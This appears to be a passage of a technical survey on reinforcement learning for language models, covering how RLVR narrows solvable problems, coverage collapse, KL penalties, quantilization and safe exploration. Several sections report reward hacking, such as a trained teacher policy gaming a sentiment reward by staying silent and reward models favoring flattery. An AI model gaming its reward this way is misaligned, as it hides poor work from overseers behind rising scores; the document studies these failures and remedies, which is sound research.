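If one attempt in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 7/8 and each of the others has −1/8, so training favors the correct one. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

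*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new ways of reasoning provide no reward signal. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts. A researcher who samples 1,024 attempts has an 87 percent chance of seeing a success and counting the problem as solvable. A training group of eight attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of including a success, so in training the problem almost always counts as a failure.

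Performance on such problems can also get worse. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that losses at large k concentrate on problems where the base model's correct answers are too rare to appear reliably in training groups. Training on easier problems also changes the model's behavior on these harder ones, because the same network answers both.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) describes this mathematically, treating a model as a mixture of strategies that it applies to all problems. Suppose that, of 100 problems, 80 can be solved only with strategy X and 20 only with strategy Y. A model that uses X 80 percent of the time solves 68 percent of the problems on one attempt and about 97 percent within eight attempts. If training raises X's share to 99 percent, the model solves 79 percent on one attempt but only about 82 percent within eight. The paper proves that once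 strategies specialize in this way, any update that raises the overall success rate on one attempt must lower the success rate on some problem. A model that learned to recognize which problems need Y could avoid this tradeoff, because it would no longer use the same mixture for every problem.

### Questions gained and questions lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) measured such changes question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They define a model's *empirical support* as the set of questions on which it produces at least one verified success within a fixed number of attempts. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question in most other subjects. They then compared each model's empirical support before and after RLVR to see which questions it gained and lost.

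| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Every model lost more solvable questions than it gained, but kept most of those it started with.

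Training greatly improved reliability in some cases. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL answered 96 percent correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for its base model. Both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 4 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved 40 percent and the trained model 30 percent.

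ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model had not and lost 175 that the base model had solved. Losses outnumber gains partly because the base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left only 841 to gain. ProRL gained 5.7 percent of the 841 and lost 6.8 percent of the 2,563, so the two rates are much closer than the counts. Luck in sampling can't explain the difference between the counts, because gains and losses would be about equal if training had changed nothing.

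Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses, since the checker often reads only the final answer. Across several mathematics tests, ProRL's training reduced the entropy of the model's final answers from 1.30 to 0.66. A model that gives fewer different answers has fewer chances to guess the right one by chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false successes can affect the results when a model makes thousands of attempts.

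Guessing is probably not the whole explanation, though. In every reported comparison, reasoning that two other models had written for the lost questions was less predictable to ProRL than to its base model. This suggests that training had moved ProRL away from some lines of argument as well as some guesses.

Protecting variety in individual tokens may not keep a model's answers varied, because a model can vary its wording more and still reach the same conclusion more often. ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while its answers became more alike.

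In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. One copy learned by DAPO, a form of RLVR, and the other by supervised training on written solutions. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative questions, the results were:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 63% |
| DAPO | 41% | 55% |
| Supervised training | 36% | 67% |

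With 256 attempts, supervised training matched or improved on the base model's total on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. Broader coverage was therefore possible from the same starting model and dataset. But the comparison doesn't isolate the update rule, because supervised training uses solutions that the model might never have written itself.

### Evidence that training adds new solutions

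Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems that the base model had solved.

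Chance could produce some of these apparent gains. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, it will still fail all 256 about 37 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed. On two difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's level. When they instead used only problems with some successes, pass@256 generally fell, and it fell further when the success rate on those problems was higher.

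In this experiment, the model could learn from groups in which every attempt failed because the researchers did not subtract the group's average reward. Each wrong attempt received a reward of −1, so training made it less likely and shifted probability to the model's other possible outputs. This can make a rare correct answer more likely, although the update does not identify that answer as correct.

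They argue that the losses occur because most RLVR updates can't improve pass@256. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, it is already practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can only make the model more reliable, while somewhat reducing the variety of its answers. One success in a group of eight doesn't prove that the true rate is one in eight, but even allowing for this uncertainty, they estimate that 97 percent of the possible improvement in pass@256 lies in problems that the model fails on all eight attempts.

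They therefore designed a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems and ignores nearly solved ones. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO raised the base model's pass@1 from 7.4 to 10.8 percent but lowered its pass@256 from 53.3 to 46.7 percent. The new method raised both, to 9.9 and 63.3 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain in pass@256 amounts to three problems. On the larger OlympiadBench, the new method matched the base model's pass@256 of 78.5 percent and raised pass@1 by almost nine points.

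In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained much larger base models (104 billion and 1 trillion parameters) directly by RLVR, without first showing them examples of reasoning. Pass@1024 rose early in training, then leveled off while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers conclude that an early phase of discovery is followed by a long phase of sharpening, so the two sides of the debate are describing different stages of the same process.

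Tang and colleagues also say that the knowledge a model gained before RLVR sets a "rigid upper bound" on what it can learn. The plateau alone doesn't establish this, because a curve can also level off when a test has few unsolved problems left or when training supplies too few difficult ones. They themselves recommend making the training problems harder as the model improves.

### Metrics, training length and size

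Much of the disagreement is about how to describe similar results. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that models became able to solve some new questions but lost the ability to solve a larger number. Researchers will see shrinkage if they look only at the total and expansion if they follow the questions the model couldn't solve at first, so neither measure can replace the other.

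Learning a format can also look like gaining a new ability. If a base model reaches the right answer but writes it in a form the checker rejects, training it on the format will seem to teach it to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found many such answers from ProRL's base model on a collection of puzzles. They clarified the instructions and accepted more ways of writing an answer, which made their comparison stricter than ProRL's own.

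In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated formatting from reasoning in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They found that a short period of training mostly strengthened internal features related to layout, such as step breaks and the markers around an answer. When they strengthened those features directly in the base model, its score under a strict checker rose from 5 to 19 percent, about the same as after training. Under a lenient checker that ignored format, the score changed only modestly.

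When a related 1.5-billion-parameter model always gave its most likely answer, it solved 29 arithmetic word problems after training that it had failed before. The base model solved each of them within 64 random attempts. A study that compared only single answers would have counted these as new abilities.

Training length matters as well, but the studies don't support a simple rule to stop early. Between epochs 5 and 20 of the run by Chen and colleagues, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Wu and colleagues found a similar decline in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during DAPO training. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 OlympiadBench questions that it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61. But when Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000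 steps after progress seemed to stop, accuracy under the lenient checker rose from 30 to 41 percent. Long training can thus improve reasoning on typical attempts even where it makes rare solutions harder to find.

Larger models may lose less of what their base models could do. ProRL, with 1.5 billion parameters, could no longer solve 6.8 percent of the questions that its base model could solve, while the two 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1 percent. Tang and colleagues saw a plateau rather than a decline in a trillion-parameter model. These models also differ in training methods and data, so size may not be the reason.

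AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve, so training as a whole takes models beyond copying known solutions. But developers combine pretraining, supervised examples, several kinds of reinforcement learning and extensive search at the time of use, so these results don't show which stage made the solutions possible.

### Predicting whether a new action will be learned

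For a cleaner test, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million simple games, so that the models' starting habits were known exactly. In a typical game, the player must open a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. In most games the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never does. In a few, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the better choice is to switch.

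The researchers controlled how often the training games showed such a switch, then applied GRPO. When the base model already switched fairly often, reinforcement learning improved its decisions in both directions rather than simply strengthening the more familiar action. After one failure, when trying the key again is still better, the probability of using the hammer fell from 22 to 10 percent. After two failures, it rose from 56 to 77 percent.

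When the switch made up at most one in 232 decisions in the original games, none of 90 runs learned it. Training also cut the small probability the base model gave the hammer by between a quarter and a half. These runs had no KL penalty, so training amplified an old habit without any rule keeping the new policy near the old one.

Between these extremes, most runs learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle in the test or for none. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds before training. For each group of N attempts, they calculated the chance that at least one attempt would switch and win:

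1 − (1 − q)^N

where q is the base model's chance of doing so in one attempt at that problem. Adding these chances over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. About 35 successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch, while 10 gave it a one-in-ten chance and 80 a nine-in-ten chance.

Larger groups can do worse because they spread a fixed number of attempts over fewer problems, which limits the number of successful groups. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. Groups of 256 covered only 400 problems, and the hammer was the right tool in about 5 percent of them, so a run could expect at most about 20 successful groups. Extra successes within a group add little. When the researchers showed the model the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs succeeded.

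With more training, some runs also learned an action that had looked unlearnable. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when the training budget was four or eight times larger. Whether the earlier failure counts as lock-in therefore depends on whether someone could have run the extra attempts.

A strong KL penalty toward the base model raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, but successful groups were still the thing to count. The threshold of 35 is specific to these games, and the models had only 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, couldn't play whole games well enough for the same test. Nobody yet knows whether a similar count works for models that people use.

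Even a step that the model tries often may lose out if the model can't yet make good use of it. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, show in a simplified setting that the direction of learning depends on

chance of success if the model takes the step ÷ chance of success if it doesn't

Training favors whichever step more often leads the model to the right answer. Suppose a sound first step leads to the right answer 10 percent of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude shortcut works 30 percent of the time. Training then moves the model toward the shortcut. A model that made fewer mistakes in later steps would have learned to favor the sound step from the same problems. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a poor base model can make training settle permanently on an inferior method in this way.

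### How the best answer can lose ground while reward rises

Huang and colleagues prove that such failures can occur even with a good starting model. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, in a problem with one prompt. The base model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE can still drive that response's probability close to zero while the average reward rises at every step, an outcome they call *coverage collapse*.

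A small example shows how it can begin. Suppose the model gives the best response, worth 1, 20 percent of the time and another response, worth 0.9, 55 percent of the time. The remaining 25 percent is spread equally over 25 worthless responses. The average reward is 0.695. The model has a separate score for each response, and each update changes that score in proportion to

probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

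The score rises by 0.061 for the best response and 0.113 for the second best. But probabilities must add up to 1, so a response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average across the model's responses, which is about 0.072. The second-best response therefore becomes more likely and the best one less likely. The average reward still increases, because the worthless responses lose much more probability than the best one does.

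In this example the loss is small at first, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the loss becomes exponentially large and the average reward then stays almost flat for an exponentially long time. REINFORCE eventually recovers, but only after too many steps to be useful in practice. Sampling from the original model would produce the best response in about six attempts. The proof lets the method calculate the average effect of every update exactly, so the failure doesn't depend on bad luck.

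A KL penalty tied to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. A penalty weak enough to let the policy earn nearly the maximum reward also lets the best response become very rare during training, while a strong one keeps the final policy too close to the base model to earn that reward. In the constructed problem, the penalty noticeably pulls the policy back toward the base model only after the best response has become very rare.

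*ARMOR* (2026) gives a related reason why such penalties protect variety poorly. The usual KL penalty penalizes a model for writing responses to which the reference policy gives low probability, but not directly for dropping responses that the reference policy would write. If a model completely drops a response to which the reference gave 20 percent probability and increases all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.22. With a penalty strength of 0.1, dropping the response lowers the reward by about 0.022.

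Coverage collapse doesn't contradict the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which always gives the highest-reward response at least its old probability. The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it found the optimum, but coverage collapse happens before then. If the reference model never gives a response, even the best policy gives it zero probability, and *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that this remains true when the reward is for pass@k instead of a single success.

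### Resetting the reference

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to keep a strong penalty but repeatedly replace its reference with the latest policy. Each round then makes only a small improvement, and the next round starts from there. If every round comes close enough to its own best policy, the remaining loss of reward is at most

penalty strength × ln(2C) ÷ number of rounds

where C is the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce a best response. With C at 6 and a penalty strength of 1, 250 rounds bring the loss below 0.01. With a fixed reference, the penalty would have to be far weaker to allow the same result.

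The theorem also guarantees that, for at least 80 percent of prompts in this example, the best responses keep at least half of their original probability throughout training. The model therefore keeps producing successes it can learn from.

A stronger penalty can help a model move further from its starting point if the reference is updated between rounds. As in the running example, several rounds with a strong penalty and a changing reference have the same ideal result as one round with a weak penalty. That result can be harder to reach in a single round, because a weak penalty allows the model to lose rare but excellent responses early on. A strong penalty limits how much the model can lose before the next round.

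*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) comes close to testing this difference. The researchers compared reference resets with a fixed reference whose penalty weakened from round to round, so that both methods would have the same best policy if earlier rounds had reached theirs. The weakening penalty did better than a constant one, but resets did better still. The researchers attribute the advantage of resets to staying where the learned reward model is accurate. The result supports the idea that the route to the best policy matters, but it doesn't directly show that resets prevent coverage collapse.

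Developers of large models already reset the reference during training. Tang and colleagues replaced it every 400 steps in the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, removing the KL penalty entirely caused training to break down. ProRL's developers also reset the reference periodically, but ProRL still lost 175 questions and gained 48, so resets alone don't guarantee a model will keep its rare successes.

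ProRL may not meet the theorem's conditions. Huang and colleagues assume each round comes very close to its best policy, but they note that developers often make only one to four updates per round. Their complete guarantees for particular training methods mostly cover simplified models with fixed internal features and adjustable weights on top. The theory also treats a response as a single choice, not a long series of tokens.

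Even when the conditions hold, a model trained with resets still has to find good answers. The number of samples in the guarantees grows in proportion to C or slightly faster. If one base model produces the best response a thousand times less often than another, it may need at least a thousand times as many samples. For answers that rare, developers may do better by adding guidance from a teacher or a bonus for exploration.

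## When keeping the old behavior is the better choice

The argument that conservatism leads to lock-in includes the premise that the incumbent's habits are not the ones we want. This is true by design in the running example, where C is the best action and the reward measures exactly what the company cares about. But real incumbents often behave well for reasons that the recorded rewards don't reflect, and real rewards often contain errors. In those cases, a rule that keeps the new system close to the old behavior can do better than one that only follows the reward.

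### Good results from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies from fixed datasets, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. For those policies, they replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed.

The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on two simulated robots. The hopper has one leg and must move forward quickly without falling. The half-cheetah must run, and its episodes always last 1,000 steps. An expert scores roughly 100.

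| Dataset | Policies that produced the data | Imitation | True reward | Zeros | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

With data from one mediocre hopper policy, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true reward did. Copying that policy can't explain this, because the new policies scored about twice as high as it did.

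ATAC assigns pessimistic values to situations the data don't cover, so its policies avoid actions that could lead to one, even many steps later. Li, Misra and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. Suppose the reversed reward is −1 for each step of a 100-step task, which favors falling early. A run that stays within the recorded situations scores −100. A run that leaves them after 30 steps has scored −30, and if the algorithm assigns −2 to each of the 70 remaining steps, the total is −170. The policy therefore stays upright, because that gives the higher estimated score.

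In effect, pessimism changes the task to earning as much of the given reward as possible while staying within what the data covers. This has been proved for several methods, including MOPO.

Staying within the data helps only if the data favor good behavior. The hopper recordings stopped when the robot fell, so the longest ones usually had the highest scores. A small grid world where the goal is to reach a key and avoid lava has the same property. Runs that touched lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm from Jin and colleagues, learned to reach the key with all three wrong rewards, but imitation failed.

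Data are *positively biased* if, among policies that stay within the data, any that scores close to the best possible on the wrong reward is also nearly the best on the true reward. A sufficiently pessimistic learner can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. The data needn't come from an expert. On hopper data from random movements, ATAC scored 6 when trained with the true reward and 31 when trained with the reversed one.

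However, the researchers supplied some information that the wrong rewards lacked. They removed the moments when the robot fell, because falling would otherwise have counted as staying within the data. They also used the true scores of trial policies to choose the strength of pessimism for each dataset and reward, which a company without a trustworthy reward couldn't do. Not every conservative method benefited, either. On data from a mediocre policy for a two-legged walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81 with the true reward and 2 when every reward was zero.

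In a separate set of safety tests, the researchers deleted every unsafe step from the data and trained ATAC as usual. It stayed within the safety limit on nine of 16 tasks, one of them only barely, while the best specialized method for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's violations were about three to six times the limit. Removing unsafe steps is therefore a useful precaution, but it doesn't guarantee safe behavior.

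### Why broader data make the reward matter more

The two hopper datasets show a drawback of broad coverage. Using data from many policies raised ATAC's score from 85 to 102 with the true reward but lowered it from 92 to 48 with the reversed reward. The broader data contained more ways to stay upright, some of them slow, so the reward had more influence on which one the policy learned.

In the half-cheetah data, the length of a run was unrelated to its quality. Staying within the data therefore ruled out very little, and training with the wrong rewards produced lower scores than imitation.

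This complicates the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible. Varied data help a system find better actions when the reward is accurate, but when the reward is faulty, they give the system more overrated actions to choose from. A company that plans to try neglected actions should first check that it can measure their results properly.

Data can also be biased against what the user wants. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that offline training on such data may fail even with the right reward, and that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily correct its social biases. For example, if the recordings had stopped whenever the hopper moved fast, the survival instinct would have favored slow movement.

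### How well a KL penalty protects against a faulty reward

Preference training involves a similar tradeoff, because a learned reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those in the human comparisons it was trained on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, explains that the KL penalty keeps a policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

Unless something prevents it, a model can raise its reward without improving its answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they used a learned reward alone, the reward kept rising, but scores on outside tests eventually fell.

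*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests that an ordinary KL penalty is a weak defense against reward hacking. In its experiment, one language model scored another's answers during training, and a stronger model judged the results. Reward hacking was similar at penalty strengths of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

This may be because the KL formula still allows large changes at a penalty strength of 0.1. If two answers' scores differ by 1 point, the policy can multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^10, or about 22,000. A much stronger penalty would also resist useful changes, as with biased feedback.

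In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty more selectively, to preserve a chosen persona (the way a model behaves under a particular set of instructions, or under none). This cut reward hacking from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under all the instructions they tested and kept the gains in accuracy. A KL penalty can therefore work well if developers choose carefully which behavior it preserves.

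But a KL penalty can fail when the reference model already has the unwanted behavior. *ARMOR* continued training from its best model and used that model as the reference. Even with a penalty strength of 0.1, performance improved briefly and then became unstable. The model could rely more heavily on shortcuts the reference already used without increasing the KL divergence much.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty generally limits the size of a change but not its direction. How much this matters depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if extremely large errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and still be no more useful than the reference policy.

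Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives one useless answer a reward of a million, and the reference model produces it once in a million attempts. Raising its frequency to once in a thousand adds about 999 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, so even a penalty strength of 1,000 would subtract only about 6. The other 999 answers in every thousand are no better than before. The same paper proves that the penalized policy does improve on the reference if large errors are rare enough and unrelated to true quality.

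*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. Some newer methods adjust the reward itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism when choosing the best of several answers by lowering the estimated reward of unusual ones. Baldo and colleagues use a language model during training to find behavior that the reward model wrongly favors and write penalties for it. The penalties allowed longer training and improved results on outside tests.

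### Quantilization

A stricter rule limits how much more often the new policy may take any action. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule, *quantilization*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's actions by estimated reward, then chooses at random from the best fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), in proportion to how often the trusted policy takes each action. Imitation is the special case in which q is 1, as *when to use quantilization* notes.

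If harm is never negative, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy. The proof takes two lines:

quantilizer's probability of any action ≤ trusted probability ÷ q

sum of (quantilizer's probability × harm) ≤ sum of (trusted probability × harm) ÷ q

The first line holds because the quantilizer keeps a share q of the trusted policy's probability and scales it up to 1. The second line comes from multiplying the first by each action's harm and summing over all actions.

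Suppose one in 10,000 orders placed by a company's buyers is a mistake that costs $1 million, an average of $100 per order. A faulty reward might rank those mistakes above every other order. A program that always picks the top-ranked order would then lose $1 million on every order. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 would make the mistake at most once in 1,000 orders, an average loss of at most $1,000 per order. According to MIRI, no other rule with the same limit on harm earns a higher expected reward.

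The guarantee depends on how good the trusted policy is. If the buyers made the mistake in one order out of ten, the quantilizer could make it every time. The quantilizer also works poorly if ordinary actions often have extreme results, because the trusted policy's expected harm is then already large.

Separate decisions can also combine into a harm that the limit doesn't cover. Suppose a trusted trader buys or sells at random, and a crash happens only after 20 sales in a row. The trader causes a crash in about one in a million sequences of 20 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that makes each decision separately could sell every time and cause a crash in every sequence. If it chose among whole sequences, it would cause a crash in at most about two in a million.

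In the running example, quantilization with accurate estimates and q at 0.1 gives B 99 percent of requests and C 1 percent. If the company keeps the original incumbent as the trusted policy, C stays at 1 percent. If it trusts each new policy in turn, C reaches 10 percent in the second round and 100 percent in the third. But the limit on harm also loosens, from 10 times the original level to 1,000 times, so the steps that make a neglected good action common could do the same for a rare and disastrous one.

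### When the reference only imitates a trusted party

A guarantee relative to a trusted policy may not apply if the reference is a model trained to imitate that policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the person it imitates.

Suppose a nurse never gives a certain drug, but an imitator with limited data assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The usual measure of the imitator's error, the KL divergence from the nurse to the imitator, is only about 0.001. If a new policy is identical to the imitator, the KL divergence between those two is zero. But the KL divergence from the new policy to the nurse is infinite, because the policy sometimes gives a drug that the nurse never gives.

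Reinforcement learning can enlarge this gap. A good imitator has to allow for many behaviors in unfamiliar situations, because it has no records that rule them out. For example, the nurse might follow normal practice until some new event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. Before the event, this explanation fits the records as well as normal practice alone does. If describing the exception adds 20 bits to the description of normal practice, an ideal imitator that favors simple explanations gives such exceptions a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy can then adopt this behavior after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long the event took to occur.

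More data helps surprisingly little because it rules out the exception only for events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring. Their theorem concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so they also tested the idea with a real language model, Mixtral.

In the experiment, a policy wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The policy received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was capped. With a cap of 20, the policy learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came at the start, because Mixtral also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. With a cap of 10, the policy was silent less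 consistently.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred Mixtral's own version of the teacher to the trained one in 89 percent of comparisons at a total divergence budget of 20 and 85 percent at a budget of 10. Silence was no less common in longer conversations, even though the same budget allowed less divergence per token. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

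A budget of 10 lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy moved further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it. But they didn't measure this, and the silence came from a simple flaw in one reward, not from the advanced planning that their theory covers.

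The proposed remedy is to make the imitation pessimistic. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. If one plausible model assigns zero probability to the nurse giving the drug, the imitator does too, and a KL constraint then forbids it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the constraint is at least as strict as one based on the real person.

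*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) justifies such caution on the grounds that if a person would never cause some event, there may be an arbitrarily good reason not to cause it. But nobody yet has a practical way to build the paper's imitator for large models. The imitator would also preserve the person's harmless omissions along with the important ones, unless the person chooses differently when it asks for help.

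### A test for a particular habit

Since the same rule can preserve good and bad habits, we have to judge them individually. Three questions help.

The case for keeping a habit is stronger if it was chosen for a reason that still applies. A written guideline, a past accident or an expert's explanation is evidence that there was a reason. Frequency alone is weak evidence, because an earlier conservative update may have produced the habit. Even a habit that began for a good reason can outlast it. For example, a hospital may still avoid a drug because of a shortage that ended years ago.

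Keeping a habit that is probably useless can be the better choice if dropping it could do permanent damage. Suppose a company has a costly habit that is 90 percent likely to be useless, in which case dropping it would save 100 units. If the company could notice a mistake and restore the habit after losing 10 units, the expected gain from dropping it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89. If a mistake would instead cause a permanent loss of 2,000 units, the expected result is a loss of 110.

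**Is the reward more trustworthy than the recorded behavior?** Comparing the reward with a separate measure of results can show whether the reward favors the wrong actions. Li, Misra and colleagues also suggest training with deliberately wrong rewards. If the policy hardly changes, the data determine its behavior, and a better reward alone may not help.

The table applies these questions to three habits.

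| Habit | Chosen for a reason? | Could we undo a mistake? | More trustworthy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company rarely takes action C | No known reason | Yes, 100 trials cost at most 62 units | The reward, if measured directly | Test C |
| Doctors never combine two drugs | Yes, past patients died | No | The record | Keep the habit |
| A language model rarely flatters users, but its reward model favors flattery | Yes, developers trained it to be candid | Partly, since developers can restore the old model but not undo bad advice | The record | Keep the habit and correct the reward |

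## Gathering evidence on untried actions at limited risk

A company that decides to test C must then choose a method. The main ones differ in the data they add to the records, their cost and the assumptions they rely on.

| Method | What it adds to the records | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Results for every action in the draw, including ones nobody expects to be good | Many trials go to actions with long records | Any single trial is tolerable |
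| Trials aimed at uncertain actions | Results where data are scarcest | Losses come early and close together | The estimates of uncertainty are about right |
| Aimed trials with a cap on losses | The same results, more slowly | Delay | The company knows how bad an action could be |
| Fresh answers from the current language model | Comparisons between answers the model now gives | New labels in every round | The model already finds good answers sometimes |
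| Help from a teacher | Successes on problems the model never solves | Someone has to supply solutions | The teacher's approach is sound |

### Random trials with recorded probabilities

The simplest method is to choose actions at random for a small share of requests. Suppose the pessimistic successor takes A for 99 percent of requests and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over A, B and C. C then gets one request in 300.

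In the original log, C needed 76 trials at its true mean of 0.75 to overtake A. Collecting 76 new trials of C would take about 22,800 requests. By then, A's longer record would have raised the requirement to 82, but C would have 86 trials, including its ten old ones.

If C's true mean were only 0.20, the 76 trials would lose 76 × (0.60 − 0.20), or about 30 units of reward, compared with taking A. Always taking A would earn 13,680 units over the same period, so the loss is about 0.2 percent.

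The company should record the probability with which it chose each action. It can then use propensity weights to test any policy for choosing among A, B and C, including one that nobody had thought of during the trials. This works only if the recorded probabilities are accurate. If employees override the random choice for difficult customers, the weights will be wrong.

Random trials become slow when there are many situations or actions. If requests came in 100 equally common kinds and C's value differed among them, 76 trials of C for each kind would take 2.28 million requests. With one kind of request but 1,000 actions in the draw, C would get one request in 100,000, and 76 trials would take 7.6 million. Making the random share smaller reduces the risk, but Rateike and colleagues point out that weights based on very small probabilities can make training unstable.

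### Aiming trials at uncertain actions

Random trials send as many requests to A as to C, although A already has 9,000 records. A rule that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound would send the next request to C, whose upper bound is 1, and keep choosing C until that bound fell below B's 0.665. If C were worth 0.20, this would take about 20 new trials and lose about 8 units instead of 30. If C were worth 0.75, the rule would keep using it.

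But those 20 trials would come one after another, and average reward would fall by two thirds during them. The losses also grow with the number of untried actions. With 1,000 of them, each worth 0.20, the rule would select poor actions about 20,000 times before it settled on a good one.

### Conservative bandits

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among actions with unknown rewards. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a limit on how much a learner may lose while it explores. Their example is a fictional company that wants to improve its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. At every step, the learner must satisfy

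total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the default action would have earned

where α is the allowance for exploration.

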